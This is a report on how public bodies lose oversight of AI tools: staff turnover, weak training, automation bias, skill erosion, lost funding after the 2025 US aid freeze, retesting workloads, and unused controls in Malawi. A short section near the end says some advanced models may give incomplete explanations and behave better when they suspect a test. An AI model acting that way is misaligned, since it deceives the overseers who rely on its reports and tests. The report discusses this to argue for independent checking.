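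The audit found that the state had built the programs for five crucial functions itself but supplied no user manuals, and the auditors blamed the lack of manuals for users' errors. One error involved a library charge set at 10 per cent of a property's tax. Staff had to enter the rate as a percentage of the property's assessed value instead, so the correct entry in the municipality of Alandur was 1.1. Someone entered 10, and the municipality collected 178,854 rupees when only 19,672 were due.

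Anyone who knew the rule and calculated one bill by hand would have noticed a charge nine times too high. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the municipalities lacked the internal controls to catch such mistakes. They also could not explain tax discrepancies worth 9.4 million rupees, because the system kept no complete record of how it had calculated each bill. Where neither a manual nor a record exists, a successor can learn only from the departing employee, whom they often never meet.

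### Training that changed people's work

The turnover arithmetic is too optimistic because it counts everyone who attended the course as a trained overseer. The World Bank's *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008) examined how often Bank-funded training, which cost about $720 million a year, made a difference once people were back at work. The Bank's independent evaluators surveyed 548 participants in six countries. They also reviewed 37 training programmes in four of those countries, interviewing trainees, their supervisors and government officials.

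Sixty per cent of people trained as part of a World Bank project reported substantial improvements in key parts of their work, compared with 50 per cent of those who had taken courses from the World Bank Institute, the Bank's teaching arm. About three-quarters of the project trainees could give at least a general example of what had changed.

Respondents who reported less benefit gave these reasons:

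| Main reason | Project training | Institute training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned a good deal, but it was not very relevant to important parts of the job | 44% | 57% |
| Knew how to apply it but lacked resources or support | 13% | 17% |
| Relevant, but did not know how to apply it | 11% | 5% |
| Did not learn much that was new | 7% | 9% |

Few participants blamed a failure to learn, but their own impressions may overstate how much they learned. In 45 of the institute's courses, the average test score rose from 43 per cent before the course to 53 per cent after it, and more than a fifth of the courses produced no statistically significant gain. Staff who can answer barely half the questions when a course ends are a weak safeguard, even if they stay in their jobs for ten years.

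The World Bank evaluators also found that support from managers and colleagues was the most important condition associated with successful training. This result deserves some caution because the same people rated both the support and the benefit, and contented employees may rate everything highly. But on field visits, the evaluators also found that trainees often returned to workplaces that lacked the equipment, money or incentives to use what they had learned. In Burkina Faso, for example, personnel managers learned to run performance appraisals long before the government decided to introduce them.

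A comparison within one project in Bangladesh is closer to the benefits office's situation. Staff at the country's Tariff Commission received theoretical training in trade analysis, but the commission's leaders changed often, its staff did not know how long they would stay, and they got too little help afterwards. The evaluators rated the results as poor. They rated the training at the National Board of Revenue as good. Staff there learned to use customs software through practical exercises. United Nations consultants then stayed for two years, taught the board to run the training itself, and agreed to support the software remotely for as long as the board used it. The evaluators acknowledge that software is easier to teach than trade analysis. Comparing two programmes also cannot separate the effect of stable staffing from that of better teaching.

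The Bank's management disputed the evidence. Only 23 per cent of the people approached for the survey had responded, and only 11 per cent in Mexico. If people who found their course useful were more likely to respond, the true share who benefited is below the reported 50 to 60 per cent. However, the institute's own surveys produced a similar figure. Between 8 and 24 months after a course, 55 per cent of participants rated their use of what they had learned at five or more on a seven-point scale.

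Neither survey followed people for longer than that, so these shares are best used as a starting point for the turnover calculation. If 60 per cent of the ten people at the benefits office apply their training and a fifth leave each year, about three of those who apply it will remain after three years, and two after five. At 50 per cent, the numbers are slightly lower.

This assumes that the staff who benefited most are no more likely to leave than the others. The World Bank evaluators warn that they can be more likely to leave public services with low pay and no promotion on merit, since training makes them more attractive to other employers. Benefits offices that train people to examine AI tools run the same risk if private firms want those skills.

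Another weakness of attendance lists is that managers who cared little about a course sometimes sent people they could spare. One trainee in Bangladesh estimated that 40 per cent of participants on a course were there to "fill seats". A legally required AI oversight course could easily attract the same kind of audience.

### Automation bias

A trained checker who stays in her job can still become worse at overseeing the tool. Suppose she starts by reading every flagged file in full, which takes 20 minutes longer per file than glancing at the facts behind the score. She finds that the tool has misjudged one file in 20, so she spends nearly seven extra hours reading for each mistake she finds.

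A reviewer's supervisor counts finished files, so the extra reading lowers her count every day, while a mistake she misses will probably never affect her. She starts to read only the parts the tool points to. She then finds fewer mistakes, which makes the tool look better than it is and a full reading seem even less worthwhile.

Automation bias can affect diligent and knowledgeable people. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that an automated system had missed, or followed faulty prompts without cross-checking. They made errors about 55 per cent of the time even when they had the information they needed to catch the fault. This figure cannot be used to predict how often a benefits checker would err, but it shows that expertise is not enough to prevent automation bias.

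The article, an opinion piece, also argues that better AI can weaken human oversight. The arithmetic partly supports this. If the supplier improves the tool until it misjudges only one file in 100, the checker needs 33 hours of extra reading to find a mistake, and she will be even more tempted to skip it. But claimants may still be better off, because an unchecked tool that misjudges one file in 100 leaves fewer mistakes than a checked tool that misjudges five in 100, unless its checkers catch at least 80 per cent of its mistakes. The danger is that the better tool may deteriorate after its checkers have stopped looking.

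People may check less carefully when reporting an error creates more work for them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked more than 2,700 people to review an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it. The participants were not caseworkers and had little at stake, but the result fits the benefits office, where overriding the tool also takes more work than agreeing with it.

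### Skill erosion

Skill erosion, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, can leave a checker unable to recognise a mistake even when automation bias does not stop her from looking for one.

Before the benefits office had the tool, checkers decided which claims looked wrong. They compared payslips with bank statements, knew which employers reported late, and knew roughly what an ordinary claim from a seasonal worker looked like. The tool now selects the suspect claims and lists the facts behind each selection. Checkers no longer see the ordinary claims, so they lose their sense of what is normal. When the benefit rules change, they learn how the tool treats the new rule and may never apply it unaided.

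Gaube and colleagues distinguish three forms of effective oversight, from least to most demanding: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine judgement to get a better result than either could alone. Taking over still depends directly on being able to do the work without the system. An office can lose that ability without noticing, because it needs it only when the system is off.

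*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that, before the current generation of AI, used software to automate its clients' fixed-asset accounting, such as the yearly depreciation of buildings and machines. The accountants remained responsible for the results. When the firm stopped using the software after some years, they discovered that they no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves.

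The study attributes the loss of skill to a feedback loop. As the accountants relied more on the software, they and their managers became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge, and examined the results less closely. This weakened their skills, which made them more dependent on the software. Neither group necessarily noticed the decline. The study covers one firm and relies largely on people's recollections, so it's better evidence of how skill erosion can happen than of how often it does.

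The most widely discussed measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. Once it was in place, doctors used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of six points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

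Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so poor initial training is unlikely to explain the drop. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients also differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could remain.

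Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to letting the tool direct their attention, and looked less actively when it was off. That would be a loss of habit, which is probably easier to reverse than a loss of ability. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it did not test whether detection recovered after a longer period without AI.

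Either explanation would be a problem for the benefits office, where checkers look for errors in a monthly sample of unflagged claims without guidance from the tool. If they have become worse at finding errors unaided, they will find fewer in the sample, and the office may conclude that the tool has improved. A drop as large as the one in Poland, about a fifth of the original rate, would reduce the nine errors expected in a quarter to about seven, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

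It is unclear how far these results apply to office work. The World Economic Forum article raises the question of when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the judgement that comes from drafting them, but it includes no measurements. It also notes that the AI company Anthropic, whose data show heavy AI use in skilled office work, declines to predict widespread deskilling. Some lost skills do not matter, such as calculating depreciation by hand when reliable software does it, but the loss matters for oversight if the same people must still catch the software's mistakes or do its work when it stops.

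### What override rates reveal

Few public bodies publish how often their staff override a tool's output, and the available rates are low. In 2014 Polish job centres began using a questionnaire that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers kept the system's rating in about 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation.

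Both tools are far simpler than current AI models, but the clerks and officers, like the benefits office's checkers, had the formal right to disagree, a heavy workload and a ready-made answer on the screen.

A low override rate can mean that the tool is accurate and leaves staff little to correct, so it does not prove automation bias. But the rate does limit how many errors staff can be correcting. If the Polish questionnaire had put 5 per cent of people in the wrong profile, clerks who changed 0.58 per cent could have corrected at most 12 per cent of the mistakes. With the same error rate, Spanish officers, whose override rate was about 5 per cent, could have corrected every error, but only if every override was right.

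Overrides are often wrong. Gaube and colleagues cite research in which human oversight introduced new inaccuracies and biases. An office that rewarded its checkers for overriding the tool could therefore raise its override rate and make its decisions worse. To judge the rate, the office needs some files whose correct answers it already knows, such as seeded cases, which are test files with a known error.

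Changes in the override rate over time are easier to interpret than a single figure. Suppose checkers overrode 8 per cent of the tool's flags in the first six months after the handover and 2 per cent three years later. The supplier may have improved the tool, in which case an independent check of a few dozen files should find fewer mistakes. If the tool's error rate has not changed, the checkers are missing more of its errors than before. Turnover can produce the same decline as automation bias, because new checkers who never learned the tool's weak spots have little reason to question it. The office would need to compare the override rates of long-serving and recent staff to tell which is the cause.

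### What repeating the course can restore

The obvious response to either problem is to repeat the consultants' course, which works well for turnover. If the benefits office trained all its new starters once a year, and a fifth of its staff left evenly over the year, about 10 per cent of the team would be untrained on average. With a course every two years, the average would be about 19 per cent. If the course were never repeated, 49 per cent would be untrained after three years.

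New staff don't know what the score measures, where the tool is weak or who can switch it off, but a course can teach them. The original materials will need updating as the tool and the benefit rules change, and someone in the office must be able to teach from them. The course also has to be relevant to people's work, or the office will repeat the main failure that the World Bank evaluators found. Trained staff also have to use what they know. In Malawi, trainees stayed but controls in the finance system went unused.

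Long-serving checkers already know most of what the course contains. They can define automation bias and still accept a wrong score late on a Friday, because the daily target and the extra form haven't changed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from an AI model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85 per cent on average and the second 73 per cent.

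The experiment had no group without AI, so the gap may partly reflect the loss of good advice on three cases as well as the harm done by bad advice. It also had no untrained group, and training may have narrowed the gap. But 20 hours of instruction did not fully protect the doctors from faulty advice, and most checkers are likely to get far less teaching than that in a refresher course.

Skill erosion is even harder to repair in a classroom, because it comes from a lack of practice and most courses offer little practice. Only 43 per cent of the project trainees in the World Bank survey said their course had spent significant time on practical exercises, and the median course at the World Bank Institute lasted three days. Even if the benefits office spent three seven-hour days entirely on checking claims without the tool, each checker would complete only 42 claims at half an hour each. If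 she normally handles 100 flagged claims a month, she would then go back to checking 1,200 a year with the tool's score in front of her.

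## Funding, technical access and upkeep after the contract

Even a well-trained checker needs a working login, records to check and someone to call when the data look wrong. The budget of a consultant-led governance project often covers these things, and the public body may not learn what they cost until the consultants have gone.

### What project money pays for

Suppose the benefits office's consultants leave in June 2027. Until then they ran the oversight dashboard on their own cloud account, employed a data analyst to match the tool's scores with outcomes, paid the supplier for support, and retested the tool whenever it changed. The office's recurrent budget covers the tool, because the office needs a ranking to choose which claims to check, but it may include no money for the dashboard, the analyst, supplier support or retesting.

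| Item | What it gives the overseers | What happens when payment stops |
|---|---|---|
| Software licences | Use of the dashboard and testing software | Access ends on the renewal date |
| Hosting | A server that stores logs and runs the dashboard | Staff can't open the logs, and may lose them |
| Data staff | Clean inputs, scores matched with outcomes | Records arrive late, then with gaps |
| Support contract | Repairs, security fixes, answers to questions | Nothing visible until the first fault |
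| Retesting | Evidence that the current version works | Nothing visible, but the last test result gets older |

These losses would happen at different times. Staff leave when their notice ends, a subscription lapses when nobody renews it, and a missed update does no visible harm until something breaks. The first months after a planned handover can therefore pass without trouble. If the consultants had paid for hosting until December, the office might assume the dashboard was free when it set its next budget in the autumn.

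### The withdrawal of US aid in 2025

On 20 January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and it then ordered its contractors to stop work. The freeze affected dozens of countries at once and left no time to hand work over. The episode is good evidence of which services had relied on outside money, but those services would probably fail more slowly after a planned exit.

Central databases went offline within days. PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV abroad, lost its data systems on 27 January, according to Michigan Public (2025). DATIM, the programme's global database, went offline almost overnight, according to *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025), an article by the developers of DHIS2, a widely used health-data system.

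Staff who were paid from project funds left within weeks. *Sustaining Gains for M&E of HIV Service Delivery* (Sachathep, 2025) reports that countries in a network of HIV programmes had lost data clerks, which interrupted data entry, reporting and analysis. Some electronic record systems had shut down, and users had been locked out of others.

The best-known lockout was in Kenya, where the health ministry managed the country's electronic patient records but an organisation funded by USAID, the US aid agency, ran the server that held them. The records became inaccessible after the stop-work orders, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. The DHIS2 developers date the loss of access to March. On 28 March, civil society groups wrote to Kenya's data protection commissioner about reports that public clinics had gone back to paper registers.

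Accounts of the ministry's view conflict. In its internal briefing of 10 March for the president and cabinet, the ministry treated data management systems as vulnerable, according to Devex's *Kenyan govt internal memo warns of 'domino effect' of US health cuts*. But according to a headline linked from The Eastleigh Voice's *Sh374.9 billion HIV funding crisis puts over 1.37 million Kenyans at risk*, the ministry said the cuts would not affect HIV data or patient records. *A Year After USAID* (Powell and Badiee, 2026) counts Kenya and Zambia among the countries that lost access to critical health data systems "temporarily", so access evidently returned, but it gives no dates.

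The Kenyan ministry had the authority to manage the records but did not control the machine that stored them. The benefits office would be in the same position if its contract made it the owner of the logs but they were stored in the consultants' cloud account.

Smaller losses at lower levels are harder to spot. For *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*, Tantum, Anderson and colleagues (2026) visited 34 government-run health facilities in three districts of Zambia in April and May 2025. At 24 of them (71 per cent), a senior or knowledgeable member of staff reported changes due to the US cuts. Ten of the 24 had fewer non-medical staff, eight had fewer medical staff and six had less medicine.

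None of the changes recorded at this level concerned patient records or internet access. Those problems came up only in the researchers' interviews with 330 individual workers. Several said that a USAID-funded internet connection had recently stopped, which slowed their work with electronic records, and one said that the facility now struggled to send its reports on time. A manager thinking about the effect of a budget cut will probably think of missing nurses before missing data. The manager of the benefits office might report a shortage of checkers and never mention that the outcome data had stopped arriving.

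The Zambian study can't show how much of the damage the cuts caused. Tantum and colleagues picked the facilities deliberately, had no measurements from before the freeze and could not interview people who had already lost their jobs. About half of the workers described no change in the health system. Results were also mixed in a broader survey of 76 HIV clinics and programmes in 32 countries, where nearly half reported disruption to HIV services, according to CUNY SPH's *U.S. funding freeze linked to HIV care disruptions in 32 countries* (2026).

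Together, these reports suggest an order of failure. Access to centrally run databases ended within days, and project-funded staff were gone within weeks. Hosted record systems and internet connections were lost within about four months. Training and modernisation suffered over the rest of the year. No study followed a single system through the whole sequence, so the order is inferred from different countries and could differ in any one of them.

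### Why surveys of health data systems disagree

Estimates of how many health data systems kept working in early 2025 range from a third to all of them. The lowest comes from a rapid survey that the Health Data Collaborative ran in February, which received 79 responses from 37 countries. Of the systems that respondents reported on, 33.3 per cent were fully operational and 69.7 per cent had disruptions to data management and reporting.

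The highest figure comes from the developers of DHIS2 at the University of Oslo. DHIS2 is free, open-source software for collecting health statistics. Clinics send in routine totals, such as the number of births or malaria cases, and the ministry uses them to compare districts and plan supplies. Ministries in more than 90 countries use DHIS2, 75 of them nationwide. The university also coordinates 23 local support groups, known as the HISP network, which help ministries set up their systems, train staff and solve technical problems. When the cuts came, the developers asked these groups about each country's system and reported in April that every national system was still online.

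The World Health Organization collected information from 108 of its country offices, according to Down To Earth's *Health systems in poor countries at risk* (2025). More than 40 per cent of countries had disruptions to key information systems, according to POZ.

| Source | Who supplied the information | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Data Collaborative | 90% non-governmental bodies, 10% government agencies | Whatever systems respondents reported on | 33.3% fully operational |
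| DHIS2 developers | Local groups that support DHIS2 | National DHIS2 systems | All online, some with disruptions |
| World Health Organization | Its own country offices | Disease surveillance, laboratory, reporting and survey systems | Disruptions in over 40% of countries |

Much of the difference comes from who answered. Only about eight of the Health Data Collaborative's 79 responses came from government agencies. The rest came from non-governmental bodies, many of which probably worked with the donor-funded project databases that the cuts closed. The HISP groups, which specialise in DHIS2, support national systems that belong to ministries. People working with such different systems would give different answers even if everyone was accurate.

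The surveys also used different criteria. A system is online if its server runs and people can log in, but it is fully operational only if people also enter, check and use the data. Both results could therefore describe the same system. The DHIS2 developers themselves found examples. In some places, data collection had stopped for programmes such as tuberculosis because US project money had paid the staff. In others, US agencies had funded the entire core technical team, which was now on furlough. These systems ran the same software as those that held up better, so the software alone can't explain the difference.

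The DHIS2 team was also assessing its own product, in an article where it urged donors to invest in DHIS2. The team relied on groups whose work is to support the product, called the survey informal, and published no country-by-country results. Many of the bodies that answered the Health Data Collaborative also stood to gain if donors saw the damage as severe.

Kenya is a possible exception to the claim that every national system stayed online. A day after the DHIS2 article appeared, UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) relayed media reports that the country's aggregate health data were not accessible through DHIS2. Talk Africa also lists the suspension of Kenya's health information system among the effects of the cuts, but it was covering UNAIDS's findings, so it may not be independent confirmation. The journalists may have confused DHIS2 with the patient-record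 system, which did go down.

An analysis from outside the DHIS2 team supports a weaker version of the team's claim. Sachathep compared the share of health facilities that failed to report to the national database in nine countries between January 2024 and March 2025, and found that it rose in only a few. In one, it rose from 4 per cent in December to 10 per cent by February. However, the number of viral-load results, which show whether HIV treatment is working, fell more than 20 per cent below its 2024 average in eight of 15 countries. Facilities can keep filing monthly totals while their services, or the detailed records behind the totals, deteriorate.

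Most national reporting systems probably kept running in the first months, many with fewer staff. The DHIS2 developers credit years of investment in local staff and ownership, and the low cost of the data. A clinic without a computer can send its totals on paper for a district office to type in, whereas a patient-record system needs a working connection wherever a nurse sees a patient. In Sri Lanka, the government fully funds the DHIS2 systems for maternal and child health. In Uganda, the ministry gets backup support from its local HISP group, which remains when a project ends. But the HISP network also relies on donors, since grants from global health institutions and development agencies have paid for most of the Oslo team's work.

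Better numbers may come from a planned global survey of people who produce and use development data. AidData's *Development depends on data. How do we make that data more resilient?* sets out the plans, which include questions about the effects of the aid cuts.

### What recovered by 2026

Some services came back, usually because another outside funder stepped in. The Demographic and Health Surveys are household surveys that many poorer countries rely on for figures such as child mortality. The United States had supported them for more than 40 years. *When health data go dark* (Khaki, Molenaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the freeze, the programme's US staff could no longer approve new users or requests for data. Malawi, Zimbabwe, Zambia and Nigeria had finished collecting data but had no full reports or datasets. Ministries or statistical agencies held the data from their countries'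 earlier surveys but had no assured arrangements for storing and sharing them.

The Gates Foundation then provided 39 million dollars and Bloomberg Philanthropies another 4 million, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). King reported in *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users* that the data archive had reopened to new users. By May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. Countries whose surveys had never relied on USAID money continued them without interruption.

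The rescue put visible products ahead of upkeep. According to PRB, a Gates Foundation representative acknowledged that it had not yet covered questionnaire updates, capacity-building tools or health facility assessments. The rescue is another temporary project, as its grant ends in 2028. In May 2026 ICF, a company that works on the surveys, began looking for partners to host backup copies of the archive because it recognised the danger of relying on a single host.

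National statistical offices made similar choices about what to protect. The Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys' *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025) drew on replies from 68 of 130 offices in low- and middle-income countries, 45 of which had lost funding since January 2025. Only 27 per cent of those 45 coped by delaying surveys or censuses. The cuts most often did severe damage to innovation and modernisation, in 33 per cent of the offices. Even so, they affected 181 surveys, of which about one in six were cancelled and three in ten delayed.

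Moving essential costs into the recurrent budget, which is the usual advice, gives the benefits office's sampling a better chance than project money does, but it won't protect the work from a finance director looking for savings. The non-profit Open Data Watch recommends permanent posts and separate budget lines for operating and maintaining health information systems, and warns that it is risky for short consultancies to replace lasting capacity inside ministries, according to DHIS2's *New report highlights urgent need to rebuild and sustain health data systems* (2025). But 71 per cent of the 45 statistical offices had lost money from their own governments, nearly as many as the 80 per cent that had lost it from international organisations.

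PEPFAR, by contrast, kept collecting data but stopped publishing them. *PEPFAR's Missing Data* (Godbole, 2025) reported in October that the programme had released nothing new all year, although its partners were still reporting on the main indicators. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) reports that the State Department published figures for July to September 2025 the following April, and blamed reporting and implementation difficulties for the absence of the three earlier quarters. But PEPFAR had accidentally released data for all four quarters in January 2026, according to amfAR's *PEPFAR Program Status* (2026). Similarly, the supplier of the benefits office's tool could hold complete logs that nobody in the office can open.

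The published figures were also harder to interpret than earlier ones. During 2025 PEPFAR made reporting on its programme for orphans and vulnerable children optional. The reported number of people served by the programme fell from 6.5 million to 1.7 million in a year. Kates and colleagues point out that the fall may reflect fewer services, fewer reports or both. Similarly, if the benefits office stopped requiring checkers to record their overrides, it couldn't tell whether a falling count meant fewer overrides or less recording.

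This is one reason the harm from lost monitoring is hard to measure. Devex's *One year after US aid freeze* (2026) reports that in January 2026 officials believed HIV infections and deaths had risen, but could not measure the increase properly because their data still had gaps.

### Changes to the model or the data

Health statistics need upkeep mainly so that people can keep collecting them. Government finance systems also need upkeep, as poor maintenance in Malawi has shown. AI tools need more upkeep than either, because a tool can start behaving differently while its name, interface and contract stay the same.

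The supplier might retrain the benefits office's tool on newer claims or change how much weight it gives to a missing payslip. If the tool runs on another company's language model and that company retires the model, the supplier must switch to a new one, whether or not the office wants the change. Any of these changes can alter which 400 claims the tool flags. The consultants' test results would then apply only to a version the office no longer uses.

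Accuracy can also fall without any change to the tool, because it still applies patterns from earlier claims when new claims no longer fit them. A factory closure might lead hundreds of people with redundancy pay to claim for the first time, or a change in the law might make a once-suspicious pattern of income normal. The supplier has no update to announce and may not know that anything is wrong. The office can find out only from its own recent claims, which is another use for the monthly random sample.

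Existing procedures may miss both kinds of change. The German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied mostly sought approval only when they changed a project themselves, so a supplier's update would not prompt a review unless somebody in the agency knew about it. The researchers argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks across several computer systems, will make such occasional approvals even less adequate. They want the departments that use the agents to do much of the oversight, with some central control. Checkers are well placed to notice odd scores, but someone with the time and access would still need to find the cause.

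### Access needed for a retest

The office needs to know when the tool has changed so that it can retest it. Advance notice from the supplier is best, since it allows a test before the new version affects any claimant. If no notice comes, a version number stored with every score provides some protection. Suppose the share of flagged claims that contain an error drops from 30 to 20 per cent. An analyst who can see that the drop began on the day version 5 replaced version 4 knows to examine the new version. Without version numbers, she may spend weeks trying to work out whether the claimants or the checkers have changed.

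She also needs logs that show the tool's score, the checker's decision, the eventual outcome and the inputs as they stood when the tool scored the claim. The live claims database is a poor substitute because staff update it. A claimant who was between jobs in March may have an employer by June, and a test on the June record would give the tool information it did not have at the time.

The test data should include claims that the tool did not flag and whose right answer a checker has established. The office should withhold some of these claims from the supplier, which might otherwise tune the tool to them. It should also replace old claims as the rules change, or the tool may keep passing a test based on benefits law that no longer applies.

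Finally, someone must be able to run the new version on these claims without affecting real payments. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, only the supplier can provide that access. An office that wants it is in a much stronger position if it writes it into the contract before signing.

Good access can make a retest far more informative. Suppose the analyst runs the new version on last month's 4,000 claims, and it flags 360 of the 400 claims that the old version flagged, plus 40 others. Checkers have already reviewed the 40 claims that the new version would drop, so the logs record how many contained an error. Only the 40 newly flagged claims need checking, which takes 20 hours at half an hour each. If 12 of the dropped claims contained an error and only six of the new ones do, the update would have caught six fewer errors that month. A gap of that size could still be due to chance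 and might not hold in other months, so the analyst should repeat the comparison on another month's claims before rejecting the update.

If the office has no old scores, stored inputs or test copy, it can wait until the new version is live and spend the same 20 hours checking 40 of its outputs. If the old version misjudged one file in 20, the office would expect two mistakes. It might decide to raise the alarm at five or more, which would happen by chance only about 5 per cent of the time if the error rate had not changed. But if the new version makes twice as many mistakes, the office would see five or more in only 37 per cent of such tests. It would therefore miss the problem more often than it found it, and the mistakes would affect claimants in the meantime.

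Comparing the two versions does not reveal errors among the 3,560 claims that neither version flagged, so the office must keep drawing its random sample. The comparison also takes more staff time after a large update. If the two versions agreed on only 200 of the 400 claims, the checkers would have 200 new files to read, and the retest would take 100 hours.

### Advanced models that are harder to monitor

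Logs are less useful if they don't show how a system reached its result. A language model can explain its answer, but the explanation may leave out some of what determined that answer.

Many of the tools that public bodies use are much simpler. A tool that calculates a fraud score from 30 facts about a claim doesn't produce written reasoning, so none can be hidden from its overseers, and it can't distinguish a test claim from a real one. The overseers are far more likely to have trouble with a late employer file, an unannounced update or a deleted log.

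Incomplete explanations matter more when an agency uses an advanced language model to read whole case files, or an AI agent that can act on them. Staff may rely on the model's written explanation to decide whether to trust a recommendation. After the supplier moves to a newer model, the explanations may look the same but leave out more of what determined the result. Retests may also become less reliable, because the output of some advanced models includes suspicions that they are being tested, and such models could behave better during a test than afterwards.

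An agency that uses such a model therefore needs to check outcomes independently and not depend on the model's own account of its work.

### How many hours retesting takes

A public body can estimate its yearly workload as

hours needed = number of systems × material changes per system × hours per retest

A material change is one that could alter the tool's results, such as a new model or data source. A redesigned login page would not count.

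Suppose the benefits office belongs to a council that runs 12 AI systems. Each system undergoes four material changes a year, and each change needs a 20-hour retest. The 48 retests take 960 hours a year. Two half-time staff who each work 800 hours a year can do them with 640 hours to spare. If one leaves and the council does not fill the post, the other would be 160 hours short, and eight of the 48 changes would go without a retest.

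If a fifth of trained staff leave each year, as in the earlier example, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one of the two testers will leave in a given year. Their spare hours would also not cover the checking of unflagged claims. Checking 150 a month takes 900 hours a year for the benefits tool alone, which would bring the testers' total to 1,860 hours, more than they have even with both posts filled.

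The table shows the hours needed for 12 systems. The total depends heavily on how often suppliers change their products, which the council does not control.

| Material changes per system per year | 10 hours per retest | 20 hours per retest | 40 hours per retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 480 | 960 |
| 4 | 480 | 960 | 1,920 |
| 12 | 1,440 | 2,880 | 5,760 |

If suppliers moved from quarterly to monthly updates, two half-time staff could do little more than half of the 20-hour retests.

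The remaining tester in the council's example has some reasonable ways to cope with a shortage of 160 hours. She could skip retesting after updates to the systems that can do the least harm, such as one that routes emails. She could test two updates to the same system together, although she would find it harder to tell which one caused a problem. Or she could spend just under 17 hours on each retest, enough to check 33 claims instead of 40.

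None of these works if she leaves too. The council would then have nobody to run the tests or train a successor, and about four untested changes would go live every month.

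## Controls that remain in place but are not applied

A council can keep its testers, logs and supplier contract and still lose control of an AI system if nobody acts on the test results and logs. The same problem arose outside AI in a government finance system in Malawi and an attendance scheme for nurses in the Indian district of Udaipur. In both cases, the equipment worked and staff knew how to use it, but the officials who had to enforce the rules found it easier not to.

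### Malawi's finance system

In March 2003 the World Bank approved a project to improve how Malawi's government spent and accounted for public money. The project closed in September 2009, 18 months late, at a cost of about US$30 million. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group returned in mid-2015 and published its findings in *Malawi Financial Management, Transparency, and Accountability Project* (2016).

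The project's main component was a computer system for budgets and payments. The project spent its early years adapting one accounting package, which Malawi's government tested in five offices and then abandoned for a newer one that Tanzania was using. The Bank refused to finance the new package because the government wanted to buy it without competitive bidding. The government therefore paid for the software, and the Bank's money went mostly to the computer network, backup generators and training. Because the government chose and paid for the system, a lack of local ownership, which donors often blame when systems are short-lived, seems unlikely to explain what happened here.

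By 2015 about 800 people were using the new system, in every ministry and in the regional centres. Finance directors could produce an up-to-date report of their budgets, orders and payments at any time, and managers at the health ministry used the figures to work out which services they could afford. The system also had a spending control. To buy something, an official raised an order, which the system accepted only if enough money was left in the budget. It then set that money aside.

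Most of the trained staff stayed too. Between 2005 and 2011, 337 public servants earned degrees on scholarships from the project and other funders, and 312 of them still worked for the government in 2013. At the 20 per cent yearly turnover assumed for the benefits office, only about 216 would have remained after two years. In a survey, 92 per cent of the scholarship holders said they could use what they had learned. The project's short courses reached few of the people who check spending. Of 414 participants covered by a review, seven came from the National Audit Office and four from parliament, although another 45 people from the audit office received longer training.

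A shortage of money explains some of the lapses. The procurement office's website, which cost about US$1,000 a month to run, had been down for two years when the evaluators visited. But the spending control was already running, and sending an order through it cost little extra.

Officials often bypassed the system by issuing purchase orders on paper, which suppliers accepted although the rules required an order from the system. Ministries kept separate registers of their spending limits and entered a limit in the system only when they needed to. The government ran up bills it could not pay on time, which by May 2014 amounted to about US$390 million, or 9.2 per cent of the country's yearly output, according to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that the Independent Evaluation Group cites.

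Outside assessors had graded Malawi's public finances from A to D three times, twice during the project and once two years after it closed.

| What the assessors graded | 2006 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of spending controls | B | B | B |
| Compliance with rules for transactions | B | C | C |
| Annual accounts submitted on time | C | A | A |
| Audit reports sent to parliament on time | C | D | B |
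| Regular checks of accounts against bank records | B | A | D |
| Follow-up of external audit recommendations | D | C | D |
| Managers' response to internal audits | D | C | D |

The grade for the controls themselves never changed, but the grade for following the rules fell. Compliance had already slipped by 2008, a year before the project closed, so decay after the handover cannot fully explain the fall. The 2011 grades show that the government had largely stopped checking its accounts against bank records, and that managers rarely acted on what auditors found. Someone who followed only the deadlines would have seen an improvement, because the government was submitting its accounts on time and had become quicker with audit reports.

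Later the deadlines slipped as well, and by July 2015 external audit reports were more than three years late. The National Audit Office had not received the accounts, so it could not audit them, and parliament could not question ministries about the unaudited spending.

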